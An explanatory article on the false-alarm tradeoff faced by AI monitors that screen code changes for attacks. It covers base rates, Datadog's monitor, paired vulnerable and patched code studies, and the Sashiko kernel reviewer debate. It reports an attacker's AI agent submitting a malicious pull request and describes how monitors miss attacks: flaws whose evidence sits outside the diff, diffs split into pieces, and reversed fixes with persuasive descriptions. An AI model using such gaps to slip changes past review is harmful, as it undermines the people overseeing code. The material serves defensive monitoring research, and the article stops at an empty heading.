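# False alarms from code monitors on security patches, and the limits of human review

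## What a monitor of code changes does and how its errors are counted

Software companies use language models to find security flaws and write the repairs. Some also use them as monitors, which are automated reviewers that screen every proposed code change for signs of an attack. These two uses conflict because a security repair has to alter the code that an attacker would most like to alter, such as login checks, permissions, cryptography, memory handling and the parsing of untrusted data. A monitor that stops too few changes lets attacks through, but one that stops many honest repairs leaves known flaws open for longer and takes up the time of the few people who can tell a repair from an attack. The severity of the conflict depends a good deal on the relative numbers of attacks, which are rare, and harmless changes, which are very common.

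### One diff from flaw to merge

Programmers share code changes as diffs. A diff lists the lines that a proposed change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them for context. A pull request is a diff that its author has submitted for merging into the shared code.

Take an invented case. A network program receives packets whose first two bytes state the length of a name. The program copies that many bytes into a space that holds 256, and nothing checks the stated length. An attacker who states a length of 5,000 can overwrite whatever lies next to that space in memory, and may be able to take over the program. The repair is one line, which the diff marks with a plus sign:

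```
   len = (packet[0] << 8) | packet[1];
+  if (len > sizeof(name)) return ERR_TOO_LONG;
   memcpy(name, packet + 2, len);
```

Google already automates much of the work of producing and checking such a diff. Its free OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects by fuzzing, which means feeding programs malformed input until something crashes. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent (a language model that can run tools and work through many steps). OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and the surrounding source code to CodeMender, which investigates several hypotheses in parallel to find the root cause and then writes a patch. The pipeline compiles the patch in an isolated environment, checks that the crash no longer occurs and runs the project's functional tests. During the current trial, Google engineers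 also read each patch before the project's maintainers see it. According to Google Cloud, the commercial version of CodeMender also builds a working exploit in a sandbox near the start to confirm the flaw, and a developer receives the diff for approval at the end.

Kilian and Ingram describe no step that screens the patch for harmful intent. The best-documented example of such a step is at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe a monitor that covers nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. It extracts the diff, adds context such as the author and the type of repository, and asks a language model whether the change is benign or malicious. When a diff is too long for the model, the system splits it into pieces, classifies each one, and labels the whole pull request malicious if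 any piece is classified as malicious. This rule makes false alarms more likely on long diffs. If each harmless piece had a 1% chance of being misclassified, independently of the others, a harmless diff in seven pieces would have a nearly 7% chance of being labeled malicious.

A change that the monitor clears can be merged. A flag is the monitor's decision to block a change or send it to a person. At Datadog, a flag sends an alert to security staff, who decide whether to treat it as an incident. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes one such alert. On 27 February 2026, an attacker's AI agent opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories at 5:26:25. The repository's automatic checks ran the attacker's command, which failed, at 5:26:42. The monitor correctly flagged the change, but the alert arrived at 5:26:58, sixteen seconds after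 the command ran. A monitor that holds each change until it reaches a verdict would close that gap, but every false alarm would then also delay a repair.

### The error rates

Many monitors give each change a suspicion score, which rises with the likelihood of harm, and flag every change that scores above a threshold. (Datadog's monitor returns a verdict without a number, so its threshold is implicit in the model and its instructions.) Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless work. The severity of this tradeoff depends on the separation between the scores of harmful and harmless changes. Wide separation allows a threshold that catches most attacks and flags little harmless work, but when the scores overlap, every threshold misses some attacks or flags some harmless changes. A safety-usefulness curve shows the available tradeoffs by plotting harmful changes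 stopped against useful work retained.

Four counts describe a monitor's results at a given threshold. True positives (TP) are harmful changes the monitor flagged, and false negatives (FN) are harmful changes it let pass. False positives (FP) are harmless changes it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless changes it let pass. The commonly quoted rates are ratios of these counts. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industrial systems, gives the standard formulas.

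| Rate | Formula | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful changes that the monitor flags | true-positive rate, recall |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of harmful changes that it does not flag | false-negative rate |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless changes that it flags | fall-out, false-alarm rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged changes that are harmful | positive predictive value |

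The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless changes that the monitor flags, while precision is the share of flagged changes that are actually harmful. A monitor can have a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 1%, which means that 99% of its flags are false.

### From the rates to the reviewer's desk

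To get from one to the other takes the base rate, the share of all changes that are harmful before any screening. Call it b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Out of N changes, Nb are harmful and the monitor flags Nbd of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless and the monitor flags N(1 − b)f of those. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

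Suppose a company handles 10,000 diffs a week, about Datadog's volume, that one of them is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful diffs. The last two figures are invented.

| False-positive rate | False flags a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | about 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.03% | about 3 | 23% |
| 0.009% | about 1 | 50% |

The top row and the 0.03% row correspond to real figures from Lamb and colleagues, who report that early prototypes had a false-positive rate of over 10% and that six months of work brought it below 0.03%. At the invented base rate, that reduction raises the share of alarms that are correct from almost none to about one in four.

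Better detection barely improves precision here. At a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% moves precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the number a company is least likely to know. With ten harmful diffs a week instead of one, a monitor with d = 90% and f = 1% would have a precision of about 8%. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. The same monitor would score 99% on a test in which half the diffs are harmful.

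Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. In the example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Lamb and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that pass. The monitor that never flags anything scores only 50% on this measure. But the monitor with 100 false flags a week scores 94.5%, so a high balanced accuracy does not guarantee a manageable workload for reviewers.

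That workload is limited by the audit budget, which is the number of changes that people can review in a given period, or the hours of expert time available for review. If the company's experts can open 20 flags a week and the monitor raises about 101, they see about a fifth of them. The monitor's detection rate is 90%, but if the experts choose flags at random, they have only about an 18% chance of opening the one harmful diff, because false alarms take up most of their reviews.

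The single figure f is also an average over the company's mix of changes. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 diffs are security-sensitive, meaning that they touch authentication, permissions, cryptography, memory handling or the parsing of untrusted input. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of these and 0.03% of the rest, it raises about 53 false flags a week, 50 of them on security-sensitive diffs. The overall false-positive rate of about 0.5% sounds tolerable, but it is far below the rate for security-sensitive diffs and well above the rate for the rest. These numbers are invented too, but an overall rate hides this kind of gap whenever the monitor wrongly flags security work more often than other work.

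Rates this low are hard to measure. In a later version of Datadog's monitor, a more capable model investigates whatever a lightweight filter flags as suspicious. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that this version cut false positives from 17 to 0 on 690 test diffs, a clear improvement. But a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.4% would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 690 harmless diffs, and at 10,000 diffs a week it would raise about 40 false flags. Observing a rate of 0.03% takes several thousand harmless diffs, and Lamb and colleagues do not report how many their rate is based on.

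### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson was the first to make this point in computer security, and did most of the work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. An early version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, dates from May 1999, and the journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, from August 2000. He studied software that reads a computer system's activity logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in.

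He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the condition is when interpreting the result.

Axelsson imagines a small computer installation with a few dozen users. It writes 1,000,000 log records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day against two intrusions, and precision falls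 to about 2%. He concludes that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

Axelsson's argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms, and this part has weaker support. He assumes a single security officer with other duties, and believes that frequent false alarms would soon lead this person to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate each one. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested to him that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also says that his base rate is an assumption. The formula would still apply with a different base rate, but the required false alarm rate would no longer be 1 in 100,000.

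One remark in the article applies directly to security patches. In a large test of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on harmless traffic that was new. He could not get the data to check.

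Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument two decades later and found that the field still did not clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate entails. The term adds to the confusion because Axelsson uses it in two senses. He formally defines it as the false-positive rate, as Erbacher notes, but when he discusses the security officer he writes of a false-alarm rate of 50% and means the share of alarms that are false. In his example, which assumes perfect detection, the false-positive rate is 0.001%, yet about a third of alarms are false.

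### Vulnerable, correct or malicious

Counting a monitor's errors assumes that someone can tell which changes were harmful. A person who opens a flagged patch may have to judge whether the code is vulnerable, whether the fix is correct, or whether the author meant harm.

The one-line length check shows how much they differ. A crash proves that the old code was vulnerable, and the new line stops the overflow. But if a ten-byte packet has a stated length of 200, the check lets it through, and the program copies nearly 200 bytes from beyond the end of the packet, which may be somebody else's data. Unless other code compares the stated length with the real one, the fix is incomplete, although it compiles, removes the original crash and may well pass every existing test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer in this position, with a compact diff, passing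 tests and no record of whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. The diff doesn't reveal intent, because a careless author and a hostile one could have written the same line.

Much of the published evidence concerns only the first question. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports a "true-positive rate of 90.8 percent" for flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source code. Outside firms checked a subset of the findings and confirmed that share as real, so the figure is precision. Calculating a true-positive rate would require knowing how many flaws the model missed. The figure also concerns vulnerable code, so it doesn't indicate how often a monitor would mistake an honest patch for an attack.

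The same caution applies to MDASH, Microsoft's flaw-finding system. According to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, it found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a test driver, with no false positives, but Microsoft published no false-positive rate for its use on real code. The scanner's rate and a monitor's rate also measure different things, since a scanner's false positive is sound code reported as flawed, while a monitor's is a harmless change reported as an attack. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a later pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub reduced thousands of raw MDASH findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The Czech outlet Centrum.cz gives the starting count as 9,791 in *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*.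 About 1% of the findings remained, but this figure is not the scanner's precision, because the teams also removed duplicates.

A fix needs separate evidence that it is correct. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, separately counts 59 reports, 33 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 38 merged fixes from work with MDASH on the Linux kernel. A merge shows that a maintainer accepted the fix, which is good evidence that it is correct, but not proof. A fix can also cause new problems. Help Net Security gives the examples of a memory fix that changes a program's timing and a stricter input check that rejects data the program used to accept.

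Datadog's monitor is meant to judge intent, but code can look more or less malicious than it is. Lamb and colleagues note that a legitimate change to a permissions model can look indistinguishable from abuse. All three questions came up in one repository during the February attack. Datadog's own script for handling pull requests was unintentionally vulnerable because it pasted file names into a command. The attacker exploited the script with a pull request that added a file whose name was a command. Datadog merged a fix eleven hours after that pull request, and someone had to judge whether the fix was right.

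The number of false positives depends on which question the monitor is meant to answer. An honest patch is a change that its author wrote to fix a flaw, with no hidden harmful purpose, whether or not the fix works. If a monitor flags the incomplete length check and an expert finds the remaining hole, the review was well worth the time, but the flag is still a false positive on the question of intent. A team that counts it as a success will report a lower false-positive rate than a team that does not, even with the same monitor and the same diffs.

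## Why an honest security fix can look suspicious

The length check added to the network program above stops the overflow, but a short packet can still make the program read past the packet's end. Suppose an honest programmer now repairs that as well:

```
+  if (packet_len < 2) return 0;
   len = (packet[0] << 8) | packet[1];
-  if (len > sizeof(name)) return ERR_TOO_LONG;
+  if (len > NAME_SIZE || len > packet_len - 2) return 0;
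   memcpy(name, packet + 2, len);
```

This patch is correct. It rejects packets too short to hold a length, names too long for the space reserved for them, and packets whose stated name length is greater than the length of the name data they contain. A monitor that sees only these five lines could still flag most of them.

The first added line returns early, and attackers can use an early return to skip a check or a log entry further down. Zero also means success in many C functions, so a malformed packet might count as accepted. In this program the function returns the number of bytes it has used, and its caller closes the connection on zero or an error code, but the caller is in another file.

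The deleted line probably looks most suspicious. It was the only limit on the length, it was directly above the copy, and deleting such a line is the simplest way to create an overflow. It also returned a specific error, which other code might count to spot attacks.

The new check restores the old limit under another name, NAME_SIZE, but the diff doesn't show its value. A header file sets it to 256; if it were 512, the overflow would be back. The diff also doesn't show that `packet_len` comes from the operating system. If the program took it from the packet itself, the sender could set it to any value and get past the comparison. The subtraction in `packet_len - 2` can also cause a problem. Because the number is unsigned, the result for a one-byte packet wraps around to an enormous value, and that half of the check never rejects anything. The first added line prevents this, but a monitor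 that splits long diffs into pieces, as Datadog's does, might evaluate one line without the other.

These five lines are a repair in this repository, but the same lines could be an attack in a repository whose header file set NAME_SIZE to 512.

### Same place, same vocabulary

Repairs and attacks alter the same code, so one can be the other in reverse. Swapping the plus and minus signs in the diff above would remove the comparison with the packet's real length and reopen the hole. Researchers use this to make test cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, assembled 89 malicious pull requests, and made 37 of them by reversing the part of a published security fix that enforced a check. They used the complete fix as the harmless control. Both diffs touch the same function and share many of the same words, so a monitor has to determine whether each change adds or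 removes protection.

Honest fixes and malicious changes both involve buffer sizes, pointers, permissions and keys, which is presumably why Datadog's engineers found that legitimate permission changes can resemble abuse. Familiar security vocabulary can also make a false claim persuasive. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on using groups of AI agents to find software flaws, describes more than 80 agents unanimously endorsing a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against it. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt messages by observing how a system responds to malformed ones. This is a single case and concerns existing code, but it suggests that adding more models to the review doesn't necessarily remove a false alarm.

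### Evidence outside the diff

To assess the invented patch, a reviewer needs a header file, the calling function and the code that receives packets. Real patches often require this kind of context too. Chen and colleagues classified their malicious pull requests by whether the evidence of the flaw was in the changed lines, elsewhere in the changed files, or in files that the pull request did not touch. They then ran CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code reviewer, on 31 of them. It identified the actual flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in the changed files, and in none of the seven where it was in other files.

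Those failures are missed or misdiagnosed flaws, but the same narrow view can also produce false alarms. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) summarises earlier work in which language models that saw one function in isolation made up assumptions about the rest of the program. Such a model will report a flaw that isn't there if it doesn't know that another function has already cleaned the input, and will overlook a real one if it doesn't know how an attacker can reach the code. Whether a narrow view makes a monitor too suspicious or too trusting is therefore hard to predict from first principles. In Chen and colleagues' tests, seeing only the diff made models too trusting. On twelve pull requests that lacked a necessary check, GPT-5.5 blocked one when it saw only the diff and six when it had the full set of supporting evidence. The open model DeepSeek v4-pro blocked none with only the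 diff and five with the full set.

### Vague messages

A good explanation from the programmer would help, but programmers have a reason not to explain security fixes. A message such as "fix remote memory read in name parser" shows attackers where to look before users have installed the update. The programmer might instead write "tidy up packet parsing". The change then pairs a bland description with an edit to memory handling, and a disguised attack would look the same.

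Attackers can write the clear, reassuring message that the honest author withholds. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a benchmark, SEVRA-Bench, that pairs reversals of old security fixes with persuasive descriptions. It also describes a separate study which found that such framing biases language models' security reviews. Chen and colleagues therefore treat everything the author of a pull request controls as untrusted, including comments and tests. This is sensible against attackers, but it also means that an honest author can't clear a patch of suspicion by explaining it.

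Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, measured how much models depend on these messages. They merged 20 datasets into one of more than 180,000 commits (recorded changes with their messages) and trained 270 models, ranging from 125 million to 80 billion parameters, to detect commits that fix vulnerabilities. Because the models were trained to detect fixes rather than attacks, a false positive here is an ordinary commit classified as a security fix, and a miss is a security fix classified as an ordinary commit.

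The table gives their results for CodeBERT, one of the smaller models. F1 combines the detection rate and precision in one number between 0 and 1. "Unseen projects" means that neither the test projects nor any related copies of them appeared in training.

| What the model saw | F1, random split | F1, unseen projects | Fixes missed at a 0.5% false-positive rate, unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
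| Message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 67% |
| Code only, comments removed | 0.64 | 0.53 | 99% |

Training on the message alone gave almost the same results as training on the full commit. Loose and colleagues point out that this is partly circular, because some of the original datasets had found their fixes by searching messages for security keywords. The models may have relearned the search terms. Relying on the message is a weakness either way, because the message of a silent fix, one never announced as a security matter, usually lacks those terms. Even for announced fixes, Loose and colleagues cite a median delay of 25 days between the release of a patch and the public advisory.

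Larger models did better on code alone, but at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, every model that Loose and colleagues trained this way still missed at least 80% of the fixes. The best was the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next. To give models more of the surrounding program, they also added statements that the changed lines depend on and tested an existing system that follows connections into other files. Neither reliably reduced the misses at that false-positive rate. So the missing evidence is often outside the diff, but giving a model more code does not ensure that it uses the right part.

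These were open models trained for one task. A stronger commercial model might do better, but it would be difficult to test fairly. When Loose and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a bare diff, it repeatedly answered with the correct vulnerability number or commit identifier, presumably from memory.

### What the false positives had in common

Loose and colleagues then read 200 of Qwen3-Coder-Next's errors by hand, half of them false positives and half misses. Some of the false positives were actually security fixes that the dataset had mislabeled as ordinary commits. Most of the other commits contained a pattern that looks like security work, but the auditors judged it not exploitable. Many repaired problems that fuzzing had found.

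One example of such a change is a commit to the web cache Varnish, which comes from the paper's discussion of labels, not from the 200 errors. The commit fixes a command that cleared too little of a block of memory. The old command looks dangerous but gives an attacker nothing, because the program overwrites that memory before every use. A reviewer has to trace every use of the memory to see this.

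The audit is direct evidence that defensive-looking code can trigger a security classifier even when there is no exploitable flaw. The type of repair it covers is likely to become more common because Google now automates it. But the classifier was designed to detect security fixes, and a bounds check is a good clue that a change is one. An intent monitor might instead count the same check as a sign that the change is benign.

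The misses show the opposite problem. In the part of the collection where each fix has an entry in the CVE catalogue, 54% of the misses had no decisive sign of a security fix in the diff. For example, the patch for CVE-2021-44758 in Heimdal, a network authentication package, corrects a check in one function, but the crash it prevents would occur in another function that the patch doesn't change. Loose and colleagues report that they spent most of their audit time recovering this kind of context.

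The CVE entries matter here because the other labels were poor. Two security experts checked a sample of 200 commits, and a third settled their disagreements. About 91% of the fixes with a CVE entry were correctly labeled. Of those without one, only 29% fixed something reasonably exploitable, although 67% had a security-relevant pattern. Experts who define a security fix differently will therefore disagree about a large share of these commits, even after reading them carefully.

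### Patched code that models still flag

A second line of evidence comes from testing models on code from before and after a fix. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) collected 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after the commit that fixed it. The models saw one function at a time and judged whether it was vulnerable. Each model answered three times per function, and the majority answer counted.

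A pair has four possible outcomes. If the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one, the pair is correct. If it does the opposite, the pair is reversed. The model can also clear both versions, which means it missed the flaw, or flag both, which means it still raised an alarm after the repair. The "both flagged" outcome matters most here, because a conventional test would count the flag on the vulnerable version as a success and would reveal the false alarm only if it also included the patched version.

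Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models, accessed through commercial interfaces, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. The last column is the sum of "both flagged" and "reversed", which is the share of patched functions that the model still labeled vulnerable.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Patched version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 55.2% |
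| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 83.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 55.5% |

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran only two models on all 5,705 pairs, both on their own hardware. Qwen3-8B flagged 52% of the patched functions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 83%, which is much the same range.

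GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions but also 84% of the patched ones, so the first figure alone makes it look like a better detector than it is. The repair lowered the rate of flagging by only about nine percentage points. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this difference the net score. They calculate it as correct pairs minus reversed pairs, which gives the same number because pairs with both versions flagged cancel out. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy is about 55%, and Grok 4.3's is about 61%, the best of the seven models. Flagging nothing would score 50%.

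Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both versions in 53% of pairs, more often than random guessing would. It flagged 63% of functions overall, and a model flagging at random at that rate would flag both versions in about 40% of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same tendency in 64 of the 68 models they tested on the sample, including 61 smaller open ones, and concluded that the verdict depends on the text that both versions share. A patch usually changes a few lines of a function and leaves the surrounding pointers and memory copies unchanged.

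The text does contain some information about the repair. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the open models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads. When the vulnerable and patched versions were almost the same length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable one as more dangerous in 78% of pairs, although the models' own verdicts were close to chance. But the classifier relied on the code that patches add. Its accuracy fell to about 55% on the 125 pairs in which the patch had shortened the function, so it would be little help with a fix that mainly deletes code.

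The figures in the last column may overstate false alarms. A patched function may still contain flaws other than the one repaired, so Li and colleagues count a report on patched code as wrong only if it names the repaired flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk count any verdict of "vulnerable" as wrong. Some functions are also impossible to judge without the code that calls them. Cichoń and Dmitruk also used a single prompt, which told the model that it was a security vulnerability analyst. Another prompt might make models less likely to flag everything, though it would not necessarily help them notice the repair.

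### Does suspicion of vulnerable code carry over to suspicion of malice?

Neither study tested a monitor that looks for malicious intent. A monitor that classifies a patch as leaving a hole may also flag the author for putting it there. But a monitor that reads a diff can compare the two versions and detect that the new check is stricter than the old one. The models in the paired test could not make that comparison. A flaw that predates the patch is also weak evidence against the patch's author.

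The closest thing to a direct test is again by Chen and colleagues. Their reviewer, PRGuard, examined 50 complete security fixes as controls. It blocked five (10%) with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek v4-pro. These rates are far below those for the patched functions, perhaps because PRGuard blocks a change only after a separate step has confirmed the suspected flaw against the repository's code. A simpler monitor might do worse. With 50 controls, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. At least 44 of the 50 fixes were to web software's access controls, so the result may not apply to memory handling. PRGuard also assesses whether a change is safe to merge, and Chen and colleagues say it cannot infer the author's intent.

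Loose and colleagues found that a model trained specifically to recognise security fixes missed 80% of them. This counts against the claim that security fixes look suspicious, because it suggests that most do not stand out as security work, at least at the threshold used. A monitor that reacted to the same features would let most honest patches through.

Yet the same figures could still mean a heavy burden on reviewers. Suppose a monitor's suspicion score measured only how much a change looked like security work, and did so as well as the best of these models. At a threshold that flagged 0.5% of ordinary changes, it would flag about 20% of security fixes, or 40 times the rate. In a week with 500 honest fixes and 9,500 ordinary changes, it would falsely flag about 100 fixes and 48 ordinary changes. If it performed only as well as CodeBERT, which recognised about 1% of fixes from code alone,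 it would flag fixes at about twice the rate of ordinary changes. No one has shown that real monitors score changes this way, but security fixes could make up most of the false alarms even if the monitor flagged only a minority of fixes. If honest fixes do score higher, a team can spare them only by raising the threshold, and the monitor would then miss more attacks.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same malice monitor, at the same threshold, on honest security fixes and on ordinary commits of similar length and complexity from the same projects. No such study appears to have been published. The benchmarks described in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* mostly pair unsafe code with a fixed or harmless version. That design tests whether a reviewer can tell a flaw from its repair, but not whether repairs attract more suspicion than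 other harmless changes.

The ordinary commits are essential because language models also reject correct code that has nothing to do with security. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell if short programs met their stated requirements. On MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 184 correct programs. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs and accepted no faulty ones, down from 19. GPT-4o is an old model and these programs are exercises rather than commits, but Chen and colleagues' 10% could still reflect this general tendency to reject good code, something particular to security fixes, or both. If a monitor flagged 1% of ordinary commits and 5% of security fixes, roughly 300 of each would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

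## The case for making false alarms rare

One way to protect scarce review time is to reduce false alarms. On this view, people stop answering a monitor that is usually wrong, so its builders must tune it until flags are rare. Lamb and colleagues, who built Datadog's monitor, expect that developers will not tolerate noisy alerts and that security engineers will respond slowly once most alerts have turned out to be false. A false alarm then takes up an expert's time and also reduces the attention people give the next alarm, which may be real.

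High volume makes the problem worse. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, receives about 15 updates a minute, or over 21,000 a day. *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm* (Wyss, Tassio and colleagues) puts the false-positive rate of the best earlier detector at about 5%. At that rate, reviewers would face about 1,000 false alarms a day.

Axelsson had to rely on evidence from power stations, mills and ships about how people respond to false alarms. Linux kernel developers have since argued about the same question in the case of a real code reviewer.

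### How much noise kernel developers accept

Sashiko is an automated reviewer that reads patches sent to the kernel's mailing lists. It looks for bugs, not malice, so a false positive is a comment about a problem that doesn't exist. Roman Gushchin of Google announced it in March 2026 and reported that it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). He had no comparable figure for false positives, but his own reading of the reviews suggested that the tool was rarely completely wrong and sometimes raised trivial points.

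Days later Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory-management code, said he would not merge a series of patches until its author had resolved or refuted every question from Sashiko. Morton (2026) considered a hit rate of 50% "plenty high enough" to justify the time people would spend checking. He thought the checks would be worthwhile even if they meant merging less code, as long as it had fewer bugs.

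Lorenzo Stoakes, a maintainer of the same code, objected. Morton had searched his own emails about Sashiko's reviews. The patch's author had replied in 22 cases that the patch needed changes and in two that it didn't. One reply was unclear, and 10 to 15 emails had no answer yet. Stoakes (2026) counted ten unanswered emails against the tool, which gives 22 out of 35, or 63%. He also pointed out that this method counts a review as correct if even one of its comments is correct. In his experience, only about half of the comments were valid.

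A review tool can be wrong in half its comments and still make at least one valid comment in most of its reviews. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an independent analysis by a Microsoft employee, counted 466 comments in 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. If each comment had an even chance of being valid, independently of the others, about 80% of reviews of that length would contain at least one valid comment. The reader would still have to check every comment to find the valid ones.

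The same analysis found that about 9% of the comments concerned bugs already in the surrounding code, a kind of noise that a false-positive rate leaves out. Four reviews in five had no such comments, but in the rest they made up 28% of the text on average. The author of a correct patch may therefore receive a report about somebody else's bug and have to decide what to do about it. The analysis sorted comments by their wording and did not check whether they were right.

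Stoakes objected most to requiring replies to Sashiko's comments. He argued that judging a comment often takes an expert, that running the tool again often produces new comments, and that a newcomer may keep rewriting a sound patch in response to mistaken comments. He already used Sashiko voluntarily and wanted maintainers to be free to consider only the serious findings. Falcato (2026) wanted the tool to stay optional unless it became better than the maintainers. On the news site LWN, the reader iabervon worried that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to add a bug. Another reader, Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, considered the worry fair in theory but overblown, and had not yet seen Sashiko insist on fixing a bug that didn't exist.

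In *Everyone insane or what?*, however, pbonzini (2026) reported that most developers he had spoken to found the false-positive rate acceptable. He compared a mistaken comment to a question from a maintainer. pm215 (2026) replied that answering a person's question at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false alarm has no benefit. In May the ext4 file system developers decided to copy Sashiko's reviews to their whole mailing list, after first trying to send them only to the patch authors and the maintainer. Tso (2026) reported that people were satisfied with the false-positive rate. A day earlier, Kozlowski (2026) had written in *Stop false review statements* that the amount of noise had changed his mind about how useful the tool was.

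These are the opinions of a handful of developers, but they are evidence against the claim that people abandon a tool that is often wrong. Stoakes kept using one that he thought was wrong about half the time. People seem to accept a lot of noise if they can ignore it, but much less if they have to answer every comment. A monitor that blocks a merge until an expert clears the flag is closer to requiring an answer to every comment. Its flags are also more likely to be false than Sashiko's, because attacks are much rarer than bugs.

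### How Datadog reduced its false alarms

Datadog's monitor, BewAIre, began as a hackday experiment. Lamb and colleagues then spent six months reducing its false-positive rate from over 10% to the reported 0.03%.

Each alert gives the security team the model's written reason for its verdict and a link to the change. Datadog instructs the person handling the alert to ask whether the reason seems justified, whether it fits the code, and whether the author, comments or linked tickets suggest an innocent explanation. That person then opens a case, declares an incident or archives the alert. Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen explain in *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection* that the current product keeps alerts out of the pull request's comment thread. The security team therefore bears most of the burden of a false alarm, and the author of an honest patch may never hear about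 it.

Lamb and colleagues credit most of the improvement to better instructions and data. They added known false positives to the model's instructions and excluded patterns they considered safe, such as demo environments and tests of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They found no existing collection of malicious pull requests, so they built their own dataset. It contains real attacks, simulated attacks (such as credential theft, altered build jobs and subtle increases in permissions) and harmless changes, including some that look risky. The team adds examples every week, including new attack variations and false positives each month.

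Once the monitor performed consistently, Datadog ran it for several months in shadow mode, where it checked real pull requests without affecting them. Security staff labeled every alert as true or false, and the engineers used these labels to adjust the instructions. With the early prototypes, staff would have had to label about 1,000 alerts a week. Such a trial is useful because it tests the monitor on the company's actual mix of changes, including any security fixes its programmers write in those months.

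### What the published rates can support

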